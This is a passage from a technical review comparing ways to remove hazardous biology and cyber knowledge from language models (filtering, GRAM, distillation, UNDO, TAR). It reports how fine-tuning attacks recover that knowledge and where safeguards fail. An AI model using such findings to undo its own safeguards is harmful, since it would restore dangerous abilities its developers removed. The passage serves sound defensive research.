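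A simple baseline did as well on these measures. It trains a model on general text alone, then freezes it and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each subject. GRAM did better when several modules were switched on, since they worked together while the adapters interfered with one another. It also did better when half the training data had no labels, with a ratio on removed subjects of 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering single tokens instead of whole documents also works with imperfect labels, so GRAM's advantage over the best filters may be smaller.

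GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and far better than an unlearning method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say a stronger attacker should expect to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the joint work, says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also says some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

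### Copying the behavior without the weights

Filtering and routing don't help with a model that already exists. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained model, and its first experiment is the clearest demonstration so far that matching a retrained reference's outputs isn't enough to remove knowledge.

Researchers trained a small original model on English and Korean, and a retrained reference on English alone. They then trained the original model to imitate the reference's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical, so no test of outputs on such text could have distinguished them. Yet when both were trained on Korean, the original model learned it much faster than the reference. The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the same reference, and it learned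 Korean about as slowly as the reference. The results were the same with arithmetic, where the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The student models learned from the same teacher and produced nearly the same outputs, but they started from different weights. The original model's knowledge of Korean remained in its weights even after the model behaved as if it had never seen the language.

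This suggests a method that doesn't need a retrained reference. Developers can unlearn the model in the usual way, then train a fresh network to imitate it. The second step is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller models. It also avoids part of the labeling problem, because the fresh network can train on unfiltered text. The network learns to match the unlearned model's predictions about that text rather than the text itself. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only about 0.01% of the original training data.

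The quality of the copy is limited by the model it imitates. In the arithmetic test, RMU left accuracy at 62% on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, while training toward maximum uncertainty left 80% and 1.3%. Copies of the RMU model were also less resistant to relearning. Any hazardous knowledge that still shows in an unlearned model's predictions could likewise pass to its copy.

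Because a fresh network takes a lot of compute, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. With $\theta_s$ for the unlearned weights and $N$ for random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the network unchanged, and setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ restarts it from scratch. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the model more resistant, but the repair required more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a retrained reference and used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

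That fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that image classifiers resist relearning better the farther their weights have moved from the original. If $\beta = 0$, the damage moves the weights by

$$\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert_2 = \alpha\,\lVert\theta_s\rVert_2 ,$$

so $\alpha$ is the distance as a share of the weights' own length. Their weight distortion method is close to UNDO, with noise followed by repair. The repair differs in a way that matters for language models. Weight distortion trains on the retain set, which for a language model may still contain hazardous material, while UNDO imitates a model that has already stopped showing it.

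The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$, and it slowed relearning on both WMDP biology and cybersecurity. But MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods reached a similar balance between durability and usefulness. Lee and colleagues think the result was weaker because the repair used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data, and they expect a developer with more compute to do better. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. There was also no filtered version of Gemma to compare with. Korean and arithmetic are also easier targets than hazardous knowledge, because they made up a large part of the training data and are easy to tell apart from what the model should keep.

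### Training against an attacker

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, leaves the network in place and prepares it for an attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning, then repeat three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
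2. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts such text.
3. Adjust the model itself so that a copy attacked in this way would do worse, while holding its behavior on ordinary text in place.

The objective therefore has two levels. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack on $\theta$, TAR looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\; \lambda_{1}\,\underset{a}{\text{mean}}\; L_{\text{resist}}\big(a(\theta)\big) \;+\; \lambda_{2}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

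An exact gradient would have to pass back through every step of the attack. TAR approximates it by writing $a(\theta) = \theta + \delta$, treating the attacker's change $\delta$ as fixed, and applying the gradient from the attacked copy directly to $\theta$.

The defense's success depended on the choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attack succeeded. When they instead rewarded uncertainty in the attacked copy's predictions, the defense worked for the whole simulated attack.

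The table shows results for Llama-3-8B from the conference version (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025). The scores after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack | MMLU outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

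TAR is far more durable than the others here, but it loses nearly 13 points of general knowledge. The average overstates its durability, though, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. The 2024 preprint reports an average of 31.3% across 28 attacks, but it also reports that TAR did not withstand two of them, which train a small set of added weights. If those two had restored the full 70.5%, the other 26 would have averaged about 28%, and the overall average would still look like success.

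TAR also seems to block learning, which leaves open whether it removes knowledge. In one attack from the preprint, the attacker's loss on biology text stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of around 0.1%. A model that had never studied virology would do much better, because most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English. Cloud and colleagues' routed model had a loss of about 2.8 on virology papers after repair and brief retraining. The comparison is rough because the models and tokens differ, but ignorance of biology can't explain a gap this large.

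*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) then examined the claims about TAR, and Che and colleagues tested the method as well. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that TAR added no resistance in their image classifiers.

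The conference version claims less than the preprint did. The preprint said that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the later abstract says hundreds. The assumed attack is also shorter, at about 500 steps instead of 1,000 to 5,000. Whether or not Tamirisa and colleagues were responding to their critics, they conceded much of the point by making these changes. A filtered model withstood 10,000 steps, which is a much stronger defense. The problem isn't confined to TAR, as the title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) indicates.

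### The same questions for all four

| Approach | Retrained or filtered reference? | Simple baseline? | Test beyond the outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | yes, the filtered model itself | a plain term list, as the stricter filter | fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens |
| Filtering (Chen and colleagues) | yes, the filtered model itself | term matching and other cheap classifiers | none |
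| Removable weights | yes, at up to 5 billion parameters | filtering, and adapters on a general model | retraining, with few tokens for GRAM |
| Distillation | yes for Korean and arithmetic, no for WMDP | gradient difference and others, over a range of settings | retraining at several strengths |
| TAR | no | RMU, LLMU and simpler losses | up to 28 fine-tuning attacks |

Only *Deep Ignorance* combines a reference model trained on filtered data, questions about hazardous biology and a long relearning test. In Cloud and colleagues' test on fully labeled stories, removable weights resisted relearning less well than filtering did. They roughly matched filtering in the later studies, but those studies measured loss on text and used weaker attackers. Distillation removed Korean and multiplication about as well as retraining from scratch. Whether distillation can do the same for virology is still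 unknown, but a larger run could answer that. There is no good evidence that TAR removes knowledge.

A developer has to choose the methods with the best evidence before training begins. The remaining option for removing hazardous knowledge from a finished model is distillation, which takes not much less compute than training the model again.
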